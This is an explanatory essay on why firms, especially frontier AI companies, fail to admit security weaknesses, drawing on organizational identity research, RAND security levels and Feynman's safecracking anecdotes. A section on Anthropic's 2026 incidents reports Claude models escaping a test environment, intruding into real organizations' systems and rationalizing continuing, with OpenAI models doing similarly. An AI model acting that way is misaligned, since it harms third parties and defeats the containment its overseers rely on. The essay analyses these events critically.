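# Why firms resist admitting weaknesses in AI security

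## What it means for a firm to assess its own weaknesses

A security self-assessment is a judgement of a firm's security made by the firm itself or by people under its direction. Every large company makes such judgements, but they are especially important in artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies develop the most capable models. These frontier AI companies hold assets whose theft or failure could harm people who have never dealt with them. Outsiders have few ways to check how well the companies protect these assets, so customers, investors and governments rely largely on what the companies choose to tell them.

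A firm can hurt itself by reporting its weaknesses honestly. Suppose two companies have equally poor defences, but only one searches hard for flaws and publishes what it finds. That company looks worse, so customers may prefer its rival. Its report also gives a regulator grounds for an inquiry and an attacker a list of places to start. The quieter company faces none of these problems until someone breaks in. Firms therefore have a reason to stay quiet, but this does not show how often they do.

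RAND, a nonprofit research organization in the United States, accepted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that companies must work out for themselves who might attack them and how to respond, since they hold details they cannot responsibly publish. But it worried that one security team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences far outside the company. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues concluded in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that organizations and regulators lack practical ways to verify compliance with existing AI security standards. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and they disclose that they could profit if others took up their recommendations.

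### Threats, vulnerabilities and risks

Security specialists distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities and risks, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines a threat as a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that a source of threat could exploit. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its size.

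In *Being Vulnerable to the Threat of Confusing Threats with Vulnerabilities*, Johnston (2010) classes the possibility that thieves will break into a building and steal equipment as a threat, and an easily picked lock on the door as a vulnerability. Threats and vulnerabilities don't correspond one to one, because a thief, a spy and a vandal can all exploit the same bad lock, and a thief who meets a good lock can look for a window. An awkward feature of a site is not necessarily a vulnerability. A public road beside the fence, for example, becomes one only in combination with a way of using it, such as an insider throwing goods over to a parked truck.

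Roger Johnston, who led vulnerability assessment teams at two US national laboratories and has written about organizations' resistance to assessors, thinks vulnerabilities deserve more attention than threats because they can be inspected directly, while assessing threats requires guessing about people who may not exist. He was writing in a viewpoint piece, and finding weaknesses was his job, but his argument also applies to self-assessment in a way he does not spell out. A firm that starts with threats can dismiss a weakness by deciding that nobody would bother to exploit it.

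NIST's definitions cover more than deliberate attacks. A threat source may exploit a weakness by accident, so a vulnerability can let a system do harm with no attacker present. NIST also counts weaknesses in how an organization is run, such as poor internal communication, as vulnerabilities. On that reading, habitually keeping bad news from senior managers is a security weakness.

### Assessment, audit and test

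The owner of an office building might require an approved lock on every door. An inspector with a list of the doors finds an approved lock on each one and passes the building. The inspector does not check the roof hatch, which nobody locks, because the list includes only doors.

The inspector has carried out an audit, a check of whether a firm meets stated requirements. The finding is correct because every door complies. If an outside body then formally states that the building meets the standard, that statement is a certification, and it can also be accurate even though the hatch is open.

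A vulnerability assessment is an open-ended search for weaknesses, possible attacks and remedies. For a building, the assessor works out how a burglar would get in instead of following a list. She might find a hatch that can be reached from the neighbour's fire escape, and recommend a padlock. *Debunking vulnerability assessment myths*, a SecurityInfoWatch article by Johnston and his colleague Jon Warner, gives the example of a guard who falls asleep every afternoon at three. In Johnston's experience, an assessment turns up dozens or hundreds of specific weaknesses, and many of the remedies are cheap.

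Nobody can pass a vulnerability assessment. Johnston and Warner report that whenever they examine a device or security programme a second or third time, they find weaknesses they had missed. An assessment that finds few or no weaknesses should therefore not reassure a firm. They advise having it redone by people who are more competent or more willing to be honest.

NIST describes penetration tests as imitations of real attacks, in which testers mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one alone. For example, a tester might climb through a hatch, find an unlocked stairwell and follow it to the server room. This proves that the route works, and it can reveal how skilled an intruder would have to be. The test doesn't cover anything the testers had no time or permission to try.

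A red-team exercise goes further by testing the whole organization against a simulated adversary. NIST's glossary of security terms describes it as an attempt to compromise the organization's mission under realistic conditions. For example, the team would check whether guards notice an intruder on the roof, whom they call, and whether anyone comes.

A company's statement that it has "assessed" its security is harder to interpret because people use the term differently. The Government of British Columbia's *Vulnerability Assessment and Penetration Testing* uses "vulnerability assessment" to mean an automated scan that a person then reviews, a much narrower exercise than the one Johnston describes. Specialists also disagree about what each method is worth. NIST treats red-team exercises as a comprehensive examination, while Johnston lists them, with audits and surveys, among tools that are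 not usually very good at finding weaknesses, because they do not encourage people to think like an attacker or because they rest on false assumptions. A red team's value depends largely on how freely it may choose its targets, since a team told to test only one entry point will not find weaknesses elsewhere.

Audits are still useful. Locks that meet the standard keep out many burglars, and a second inspector can reproduce an audit's results. Gekker and colleagues warn that compliance can turn into box-checking, with firms improving the figures that auditors measure instead of their defences.

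### What AI companies have to protect

Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, have received more attention than any other asset. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's basic design and enough computing power to run it.

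Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Weights fill terabytes and can stay on guarded servers, but a valuable training method may fit into a few sentences. Experts consulted for the study warned that one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They judged that even amateurs could feasibly obtain such secrets through several routes, including exposed passwords, faulty settings and former employees. These routes work because of lapses by the defender, which a self-assessment should find.

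Next is internal infrastructure, meaning the networks, code stores and staff accounts through which an intruder would reach everything else. Companies also run test environments, which are closed-off systems where researchers observe what a model does before they trust it with more. In these environments the attacker may be the model itself, so Gekker and colleagues count containing potentially malicious AI agents as part of AI security. Finally, there are safeguards against misuse, such as filters and monitoring meant to stop customers from using the model to cause harm. A company can do well in one of these areas and badly in another, so a general claim to be "secure" is not very informative.

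### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study proposed a scale of security levels for model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
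| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but far more access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

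RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In mid-2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. The 32 experts its researchers interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

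RAND also lists minimum measures for each level, but warns that these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still have a forgotten, poorly guarded copy of the weights somewhere on its network. It would then pass an audit against the list without being able to stop the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, and spending more on its other defences would not make up for the gap.

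The scale also applies to each asset separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend it to research secrets, with separate levels, and note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets. A claim of "SL3" is therefore incomplete unless it names the asset. No one has settled what evidence should support such a claim, either. Gekker and colleagues say that criteria for each level, and ways to verify them, still need to be developed, so a company that rates itself today relies heavily on its own interpretation of the levels.

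The lists for the lower levels show where RAND thinks self-assessment stops being enough. At SL1, internal review is the only form of security assurance listed. SL2 adds mandatory outside reviews and rewards for people who report flaws. At SL3, the company should also pay for an elite external team to test its security, including what a disloyal employee could do, with access to its designs and code.

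### Four steps at which honesty can fail

Before a firm can respond to a weakness, someone has to look for it, find it and record it in a lasting form. The record, or a fair summary, then has to reach a more senior person with the authority and money to respond. That person has to act on it or disclose it outside the firm, for example to a regulator, an affected customer or the public.

Modest losses at each step add up. Suppose that 80% of weaknesses survive each one. Of 100 weaknesses, staff find 80, record 64 and pass about 51 upward, and managers act on or disclose about 41:

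0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured these rates in an AI company. They show that a firm can lose more than half of its bad news even if every department succeeds at least 80% of the time. Perfecting one of the four steps raises the share that gets through from 41% to 51%, while bringing all four up to 90% raises it to 66%.

Real losses are probably less even than this. If staff are most reluctant to record or pass on weaknesses that embarrass someone powerful, senior managers will hear about fewer weaknesses, and those they do hear about will be milder than the rest. Managers can compare the number of weaknesses recorded with the number repaired, but they can't count those lost at the search stage, because nobody looked for them. A short list may therefore mean either that the firm is secure or that it searched poorly.

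RAND's lists of measures touch on each of these steps. They include testing, a risk register, a programme for employees to report security concerns, and a procedure for reporting incidents. A company can have all four on paper and still lose track of weaknesses as they pass from one to another.

A firm can also repair a flaw without disclosing it, which removes the danger but leaves outsiders with too favorable a view of the firm's record. Disclosing a flaw before it is repaired may help attackers more than anyone else, so a delay in publishing is not in itself a sign of dishonesty. It is harder to justify withholding the information from a regulator or an affected customer who could keep it confidential.

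### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the building's owner assures the insurer that every entrance is secure, but at least one isn't. This false assurance could have come about in several ways.

A firm may not know about a weakness in its own AI system. Any complex system has more weaknesses than the people who run it will ever find, even if they are careful.

Or the owner may not want to know what is wrong, and so hires an inspector for the doors alone, perhaps because the last person who checked the roof found expensive repairs. Johnston's *Philosophy on Vulnerability Assessments* says that conventional assessments disappoint partly because they are done by people "who don't want to find problems—so they don't". This need not be a conscious decision, since a narrow brief, a friendly assessor and a tight deadline can each seem sensible at the time.

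In a different version, the caretaker knows about the open hatch because he props it open every summer. He has never mentioned it, either because he assumes the owner knows or because he expects a scolding. The owner, who never hears about it, gives a sincere assurance about the building that is false and contradicts what his own staff know.

The owner lies only if he knows the hatch is open and tells the insurer it is closed. Lying requires bad faith, meaning an intention to deceive. The other failures do not, though some people who avoid knowledge or keep silent do so in bad faith, as when an executive makes sure he never receives bad news. In a large company, the person who signs a public statement about security may rely on summaries of summaries and believe every word of the statement, even when more junior employees could correct it.

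The insurer receives the same assurance in all four cases, so it cannot tell them apart from the assurance alone. Distinguishing them requires evidence from inside the firm about what it asked its assessors to examine, what they wrote down, and who received it and when.

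## How a firm's picture of itself hides its weaknesses

Repair bills and lawsuits give a firm reasons to avoid learning about its weaknesses. Organizational researchers have proposed another reason, which would apply even if repairs were free. Employees usually have a favourable idea of what kind of company they work for, and some security findings contradict it. If they give those findings less credit than they deserve, the company's assessment of itself will be too favourable, even though nobody has lied.

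### Self-image, reputation, overconfidence and ignorance

An organization's self-image, which researchers generally call organizational identity, is what its members believe is central and distinctive about it. A hospital's staff, for example, might think of it as the one that takes patients other hospitals turn away. Dutton, Dukerich and Harquail (1994), in *Organizational Images and Member Identification*, point out that each member has a personal version of this identity, which may differ from the one colleagues share.

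Reputation is what outsiders think of an organization. Dutton and colleagues distinguish it from what members believe outsiders think, which can be wrong. Staff and customers can also disagree about how good a company's security is, as when staff privately doubt security that customers admire. Keeping a flaw secret protects only the company's reputation, because the people who know about the flaw still have to reconcile it with what they believe about their company.

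Ignorance (a lack of information) and overconfidence (too high an estimate of how well one will do) can each lead to a false assurance, even when staff are not protecting a self-image. In principle, an assessor could tell the three causes apart by showing the firm proof of a flaw. Ignorant staff would learn about the flaw and repair it. Overconfident staff would be surprised, then lower their estimate of the firm's defences. Staff who were protecting a self-image would look for something wrong with the proof. In practice the causes overlap, because people who are proud of their security may see no reason to check it and so stay ignorant.

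### The Port Authority and the homeless

The classic study of an organization's self-image looked at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, a public agency that runs airports, bridges, tunnels and a bus terminal in Manhattan. Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich interviewed its managers and employees in the 1980s and published their results in 1991. According to an Oklahoma State University textbook, the interviewees most often described the agency as a professional organization with technical expertise, not a social services agency. They also saw it as highly ethical, devoted to the region and good at fixing things.

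In 1982 growing numbers of homeless people began to use the Port Authority's bus terminal. The agency treated them as a police matter and used an anti-loitering law to remove them. By 1985 homeless people were also in its airports and the World Trade Center, and managers had to budget for the problem but still focused on getting people out of the buildings.

That changed in 1987, when New York City repealed the loitering law and the spread of crack cocaine put more people on the street. The police union, which was in a contract dispute with the Port Authority, circulated damaging stories about the agency, and members of the public complained that the evictions were inhumane. The Port Authority set up a central team and paid for research. By 1988 its leaders were arguing in public that homelessness was a regional problem, and they funded two drop-in centres. When the city authorities balked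 at running the centres, Port Authority staff became resigned to helping the homeless themselves, and even began to feel heroic about it.

Dutton and Dukerich concluded that members "actively screen and interpret" issues according to what they think their organization is and how they think others see it. On this account, the agency's self-image first kept homelessness off its agenda, because people who believe they work for a transport agency can easily regard the problem as somebody else's job. The same self-image later put homelessness on the agenda, because people who believe their agency is high-minded find it hard to ignore a charge of cruelty. Hatch and Schultz (2002), in *The dynamics of organizational identity*, read the drop-in centres as an attempt to preserve the agency's identity while changing its public image.

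This is a single case, and self-image was not the only influence on the agency. It had also lost its legal power to evict people and had a year of bad press, which might have led even an agency with a quite different idea of itself to change course. The case is also more hopeful than most security problems, because anyone who walked through the terminal could see the homeless people there, and journalists wrote about them. Outsiders usually can't see a weakness in a company's network, so the staff may never have to face the contradiction.

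### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to security, the argument runs as follows:

1. Members of an organization draw some of their self-esteem from it.
2. Some findings contradict the organization's self-image.
3. People discount findings that threaten their self-esteem.
4. Self-assessments therefore lean towards reassurance.

Dutton and colleagues support the first premise with several anecdotes. A salesman who had moved to 3M from a little-known firm felt more self-assured and thought he came across as friendlier. A Port Authority employee said that a colleague who ran a road tunnel might have to answer for the bus terminal at a neighbourhood cookout, even though he did not work there. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, angry customers sent oil-soaked, cut-up credit cards to the staff of Exxon's card centre.

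But people differ in how closely they identify with their employer, as Dutton and colleagues say. Some respond to bad news about their company by distancing themselves from it or leaving. A security specialist may also take more pride in her profession than in her employer, in which case finding a serious flaw would raise her self-esteem. Close identification with the firm is most worrying among the people who commission an assessment or approve its conclusions.

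Only some findings threaten a firm's picture of itself. Learning that a printer is out of date doesn't change how staff see the company. A finding is threatening when it concerns something they are proud of, such as when a company known for careful engineering learns that nobody checked whether a test system was sealed off.

The best objection to this premise is that a self-image built on safety may reward candour. Members of one firm may believe "we don't have serious flaws", while members of another believe "we find our flaws before anyone else does". A long list of weaknesses embarrasses the first firm but confirms the second firm's opinion of itself. A firm's self-image can also change. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational Identity, Image and Adaptive Instability*, argue that organizational identity is fairly fluid and that this instability helps organizations adapt. A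 firm's self-image can be hard for outsiders to judge, because both beliefs can exist in one company and its public statements will usually express the belief that it finds its own flaws first.

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing corrects the bias. Suppose an assessment produces ten reassuring findings and ten threatening ones, all equally well supported. Staff accept nine of the reassuring findings, but they examine the threatening ones more closely and accept six. The final report then contains 60% good news instead of 50%. These numbers are made up, but they show how a stricter standard for bad news alone can tilt a report, even if staff give a sensible-sounding reason for every rejection.

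A firm can counteract this by having outsiders check the findings it rejected. Some firms have the opposite bias. Security departments may exaggerate dangers to get a larger budget, and Hatch and Schultz describe organizations that give outsiders' opinions too much weight and lose their own sense of what they stand for. Rank also matters, since a senior manager who won't listen to unwelcome reports can do more damage than many junior employees with the same attitude.

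### How people explain bad news away

The third premise, that people discount threatening findings, has attracted the most research. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew Brown and Ken Starkey applied the psychoanalytic idea of ego defences to organizations. Ego defences are automatic ways of protecting one's self-esteem. Brown and Starkey argued that when these defences are too strong, an organization becomes less able and less willing to look for information and use it. On that view, a firm's self-image can influence what people search for, and so distort an assessment before it starts.

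Suppose an assessor tells a company that a contractor who left last year can still log in to its code repository. In denial, managers reject the fact and say the assessor must have looked at an old copy of the system. In rationalization, they accept the fact but give a respectable reason for it, such as a handover that ran late. In idealization, they see someone or something as more perfect than it is. They might reply that their security team is the best in the industry and would have noticed an intruder.

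Hatch and Schultz summarize a longer list that Brown gave in 1997. It includes self-aggrandizement, or exaggerating one's own abilities and achievements, and a sense of entitlement, which might lead managers to think that ordinary precautions are for less capable companies. It also includes attributional egotism, the habit of taking credit for successes and blaming failures on others. Managers might say, for example, that the contractor's agency should have told them he had left. Brown also warned of fantasies that replace reality, such as a belief that next year's login system will make the question irrelevant.

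Any of these replies except the last could be correct. The assessor may have looked at an old copy, and a company that accepted every claim about its security would waste a lot of money. This makes the theory hard to test, because an honest objection and a defensive one can use the same words. One could also question whether an organization can have an ego. Brown answered that organizations exist in the minds of their members, so what looks like an organization defending itself is many people doing so together.

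Hatch and Schultz apply the idea to Shell, which planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, in deep water. Shell's managers relied on technical risk analysis and for some time ignored criticism from Greenpeace and then from the wider public. Hatch and Schultz attribute this to an insular engineering culture. Shell later created a website to collect outsiders' opinions, which suggests that such insularity can be temporary. But self-absorption is easier to diagnose after a public relations disaster than beforehand, when it is hard to tell which companies are wrong to trust their engineers.

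Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer looked for these reactions at business schools that had all received a similar shock. In 1992 *Business Week* ranked American business schools using surveys of recent graduates and corporate recruiters. Most earlier rankings had relied on reputation, such as deans' opinions of each school's research, so some schools that were used to being in the top five or ten dropped out of it. According to Emory University's *Finding the right pond; key to surviving identity threats*, Elsbach and Kramer interviewed 43 people at eight schools in the top 20. At each school they sought out two management professors, a student editor, a dean or assistant dean, and the director of public relations.

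The rankings threatened members by giving little weight to qualities they valued, such as research, and by contradicting what they believed about their school's standing. Members responded by pointing to categories that the magazine had not measured and in which they thought their school would do well. Few seem to have denied the result. One administrator at Berkeley complained that the magazine had not looked at the right measures, and an interviewee at Carnegie Mellon said that it had overlooked how innovative the school's programme was. As Elsbach put it, "anyone can be number one if you come up with the right niche". How much people relied on this tactic depended on how badly the ranking clashed with their view of the school.

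A company could respond to a poor security assessment in the same way. If testers break into its office network, managers can talk about how well they guard their customers' data. That may be true, but the office network is still vulnerable.

The study, published in 1996, is good evidence that people use this tactic, but 43 interviews cannot show how common it is elsewhere. The interviewees' objection may also have been valid, since surveys of graduates and recruiters reveal little about research. Elsbach herself called the tactics "proactive, rather than defensive". The interviews covered how people made sense of a ranking, but not whether their schools then failed to improve their teaching. That omission matters for self-assessment, because managers who complain about a finding and then fix the problem do no harm.

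Most of the evidence in this field is qualitative, but Ploeger and Bisel (2013), in *The Role of Identification in Giving Sense to Unethical Organizational Behavior*, ran an experiment with 318 working adults. They asked each participant to imagine that their employer had been sued for sex discrimination and that a relative asked what they thought of it. Half, chosen at random, read that nobody had yet established whether the employer was guilty. The other half read that it had lost the case. Coders then counted the defensive moves in each answer, such as praising the employer or playing down the charge.

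People who identified more strongly with their employer gave more defensive answers, but the effect was small. Identification accounted for about 2% of the variation in the number of defensive moves, and about 5% of the variation in how intensely people said they felt. Ploeger and Bisel measured identification after participants had written their answers, so defending an employer may also have raised people's identification scores. Their result supports the third premise only weakly, and it concerns what people tell a relative, which may differ from what they write in an internal report.

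Uncertainty had a clearer effect. Participants used 1.72 defensive moves on average when the employer's guilt was uncertain, compared with 1.04 when it was established. If this carries over to security, assessors would meet more defensiveness about most vulnerabilities, because these remain open to doubt until somebody exploits them. Assessors would also have a reason to demonstrate a flaw instead of just describing it.

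### A flaw that is free to fix

In real companies, self-image is hard to separate from money and law, so it can help to imagine a case in which an assessor proves that a system has a serious flaw. The repair is free, takes no time and has no side effects. An attacker could still use the flaw, but no customer, journalist, court or regulator will ever learn that it existed.

Managers who cared only about costs and benefits would approve the repair that day. If managers instead dispute the finding or ask the assessor to leave it out of the report, they cannot be trying to avoid liability or expense. Something else must explain their response, and it may be self-image.

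Self-image is not the only possible reason a firm resists admitting a weakness. The engineer who designed the system may worry about her next promotion, and her manager may dislike being corrected by someone junior. Firms also have defensive routines, habitual ways of sparing people embarrassment, which may persist whatever anyone thinks of the company. We can exclude these explanations by imagining a case where the designer has retired, the assessor is anonymous and nobody's career depends on the answer. If the firm still resisted, that would be fairly strong evidence that self-image was the reason.

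The thought experiment doesn't show whether any resistance would survive, but researchers could test this by giving a company pairs of confidential findings that are equally serious and equally cheap to fix. In each pair, one finding would concern something the staff are proud of and the other would not. If staff regularly took longer to accept the first kind, cost and liability could not explain the difference. Johnston observes that many remedies are cheap, so suitable pairs would probably be easy to find. Neither the business-school interviews nor Ploeger and Bisel's experiment made this comparison.

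### Anthropic's accounts of its test incidents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became a real example in 2026 when it explained the same events more than once. On July 21, OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) described as Anthropic's bitter rival, disclosed that its own models had escaped a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own security tests. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of real organizations.

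Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30, 2026. By then it had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic might therefore have been able to keep the incidents quiet, so its decision to publish counts against the idea that it was simply concealing them. That leaves open whether self-image affected how it explained them.

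In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the test environment. The environment had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran it, but the models were told that it had none. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure occurs when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

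A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models alongside the operational failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September the company published a much longer assessment that focused on these faults.

| | July 30 | September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three | Four, including one from January 2026 that the first search missed |
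| Main explanation | A wrongly configured test environment | Biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, in an environment that was also wrongly configured |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Convinced itself that it was in a simulation; its conduct fell "short of ideal behavior" | The most worrying case; in reruns it carried on even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real |
| The internal research model, which stopped on its own | Came closest to the behaviour Anthropic wants | May have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most reruns |
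| Evidence | Records of the runs, including the models' written reasoning | The same records, reruns with altered evidence, and analysis of activity inside the models |

One can reasonably argue that self-protection shaped Anthropic's first account. The main corrections all made that account harsher, and some of the facts behind the harsher version were already available in July. Anthropic reported then that another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognized in all four of its runs that its target was real, and that this had not made it stop. It also reported that Mythos 5 had noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, before deciding that it was not on it. A company that takes pride in well-behaved models would probably find it easier to blame a faulty connection than the models.

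The July report also ended by listing ways the incidents differed from OpenAI's. For example, Anthropic had found its incidents through its own review, and its newest model had stopped when it identified where it was. The statements were accurate, but the way Anthropic selected them resembles the way the business-school interviewees chose comparisons in which their school did best. Similarly, Anthropic wrote in August that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor", because the incidents took place in another firm's environment. In the same post it admitted that its security work in the spring had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. Both statements can be true only if "internal security" excludes the way a company supervises tests of its own models.

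Ordinary learning also explains much of the change. Anthropic wrote its first account within a week of starting the review and warned that the account might change. Further searching can add incidents but rarely removes them, so a low first count is not in itself a sign of bias. The September assessment also relied on experiments that Anthropic had not run in July. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. The model usually continued unless the evidence that it was on the real internet was unmistakable. Before that result, it was easier to accept the model's own statements about what it believed. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and attributed the mistake to its wish to publish quickly.

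The September assessment also seems to be the work of people willing to face bad news. Anthropic reported that its testing before release had failed to warn of misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company also widened its search to roughly 481 million records and found no further incident of similar severity.

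Candour of this kind could also come from a self-image. In July Anthropic appealed to a "blameless postmortem culture", the practice of investigating failures without looking for individuals to punish, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Employees who see their company as one that studies the dangers of AI openly may feel that a frank report confirms who they are. But if self-image could explain both the milder account and the harsher one, neither is much evidence for the theory. To test it, someone would have to predict which findings a company's staff will resist.

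The public evidence better supports learning than self-protection as the reason Anthropic changed its account. Given what the company already knew, self-protection is still a plausible reason for what the first account emphasized, but so is concern for its reputation. Anthropic wrote both accounts for outsiders, and neither shows what employees privately believed. Anthropic also found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. They may have been reluctant to believe the warnings, or they may have had too many to check, since the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

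Evidence from inside the company could help settle the matter, such as when someone first suggested that the models' reasoning was biased and how colleagues responded. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigate the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Before the investigation was complete, Anthropic came across the records that led it to the fourth incident while assembling material for METR.

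## Defensive reactions to people who point out weaknesses

Managers usually learn of a weakness from a particular person, so they can respond by dealing with that person instead of the weakness. This happened to the physicist Richard Feynman, who opened safes for amusement while working on the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

### The safes at Oak Ridge

Staff at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, kept the bomb's secrets in filing cabinets. Feynman recalled in *Safecracker Meets Safecracker* (1985) how poor the locks on the first cabinets were. He would take a colleague's report out of a locked drawer and hand it back with thanks.

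The laboratory then got cabinets with combination locks. Each combination had three numbers from a dial with 100 positions, which should have given a million possibilities. But the locks accepted any number within two of the right one, so a thief needed to try only every fifth position. That left 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, which Feynman could try in eight hours at most.

He later found a much quicker method. If a drawer was open, he could work out the last two numbers by turning the dial a little at a time and seeing when the bolt stopped dropping back into place. He then needed at most 20 tries to find the first number. The staff's habit of leaving drawers open while they worked was a more serious weakness than the imperfect locks.

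A colonel at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, had a grander safe with brass doors and thick steel bolts. Feynman noticed that it had the same small lock, and he read off two of the combination's numbers while the colonel was busy with a report. When Feynman said the safe wasn't secure, the colonel got angry and dared him to open it. Feynman opened it within minutes, explained the trick, and advised the colonel to make everybody keep their drawers locked while working. The colonel seemed convinced.

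Before Feynman's next visit, the colonel sent a note around the plant asking each person whether Feynman had been in or near their office, and told everyone who answered yes to change their combination. When Feynman arrived, the secretaries told him to stay away from them. Feynman concluded that, to the colonel, "*I* was the danger". The staff still left their cabinets open while they worked.

The colonel's order made some sense, because Feynman might well have known those combinations, and changing them made his knowledge useless. But any other visitor could have learned the new ones the next day. The order also created extra work for the staff whenever Feynman visited, so they came to resent the man who had tried to protect them. Feynman told this story some forty years later, and he admits that he enjoyed needling officers, so the colonel might have remembered it differently.

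### Johnston's maxims

Roger Johnston, who ran vulnerability assessment teams at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory, wrote in *Physical Security Maxims* (2008) that an organization will "fear and despise" loyal people who point out vulnerabilities more than it does malicious adversaries. He called this Feynman's Maxim. In a comment that lauxmyth reproduced in *Security Maxims* (2010), Johnston added that managers had banned Feynman from the facility. In his own account of Oak Ridge, Feynman says the secretaries didn't want him near their desks, but he mentions no ban.

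Several of Johnston's other maxims concern how organizations treat people who bring bad news. The more skilled and eager a security professional is, the more likely her organization is to have marginalized her. People often call it irresponsible to point out a vulnerability, but rarely say the same of ignoring one or covering it up.

Johnston also ranks the excuses for leaving vulnerabilities unrepaired. The most common is that the vulnerabilities can't exist, and the third most common is that every security system can be defeated. In his experience the same person usually offers both, even though they contradict each other. A manager who moves from the first excuse to the second has reversed his view of the facts but still refuses the repair, so the facts were probably not his reason for refusing.

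The maxims are a practitioner's generalizations. Johnston's Argonne team had assessed hundreds of devices, systems and programmes, according to his keynote address *Smirking & Vulnerability Assessments* (Johnston, 2008). He calls the maxims "somewhat cynical and tongue-in-cheek" but also "essentially correct 80-90% of the time". He gives no count of how many clients reacted well or badly, so the percentage is not a measurement. The maxims may overstate hostility to assessors, because assessors may remember their angriest clients best, or understate it, because the most hostile firms may never hire one.

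Other practitioners have met similar reactions. According to an account in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, some clients ask a consultant to change a report so that no flaw in it counts as an imminent risk, and others call the findings bogus or the consultant incompetent. The account also says that an in-house team may lose its bonus if the consultant finds anything, which would explain the team's hostility at least as well as pride does.

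### How a subject becomes undiscussable

Chris Argyris, a Harvard professor of business and education, spent much of his career studying why capable people in organizations fail to learn from their mistakes. He argued in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (Argyris) that the smartest people find this kind of learning hardest. He attributed this mainly to defensive routines, which spare people embarrassment but also keep them from examining what caused it.

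Many defensive routines begin with a mixed message. Imagine that the head of research at an AI company writes to her staff: "Tell me about any security problem, but we can't let anything delay the launch." Argyris's account has four steps:

1. She sends a message that contradicts itself. Staff cannot obey both halves of it if a problem would take a month to fix.
2. She acts as if there were no contradiction. At the next meeting she asks whether anyone has concerns, and means it.
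3. The contradiction becomes undiscussable. An engineer who pointed it out would seem to be accusing her of insincerity, so nobody does.
4. The fact that it is undiscussable becomes undiscussable too. To say "we can't talk about the launch date" would be to start talking about it.

The fourth step makes the routine hard to detect. If an outside assessor asks the staff whether they can raise problems freely, they will probably say yes. The head of research will agree and may believe that they can.

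The Systems Thinker's *Unlocking Organizational Routines That Prevent Learning* describes a real company with a routine of this sort. Managers told employees who did not get a pay rise that the money wasn't in the budget. When the chief executive heard this from the employees, he replied that there was no budget for pay rises. In practice there was a hidden one, and the managers tried to guess its size and used it to avoid responsibility for their decisions. Together they kept the chief executive from learning how his company set pay, though none of them needed to be malicious, since each had a sensible reason to avoid an awkward conversation.

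Argyris believed that such self-censorship was the norm in most businesses, according to the management magazine strategy+business. That claim is hard to test because the last two steps leave little evidence. If people never mention a problem, there may be a routine or there may be no problem. Researchers can partly get around this by comparing what people tell them in private with what the same people say in meetings. A difference shows that people are holding something back, though it doesn't prove that a routine exists.

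### Concerns that nobody raises

In organizational silence, employees never raise the concern, whereas a defensive routine can start after someone has spoken up. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, used the term for employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems, and treated it as a property of whole organizations rather than a failing of timid individuals. Employees keep quiet because they think that speaking up is dangerous or useless.

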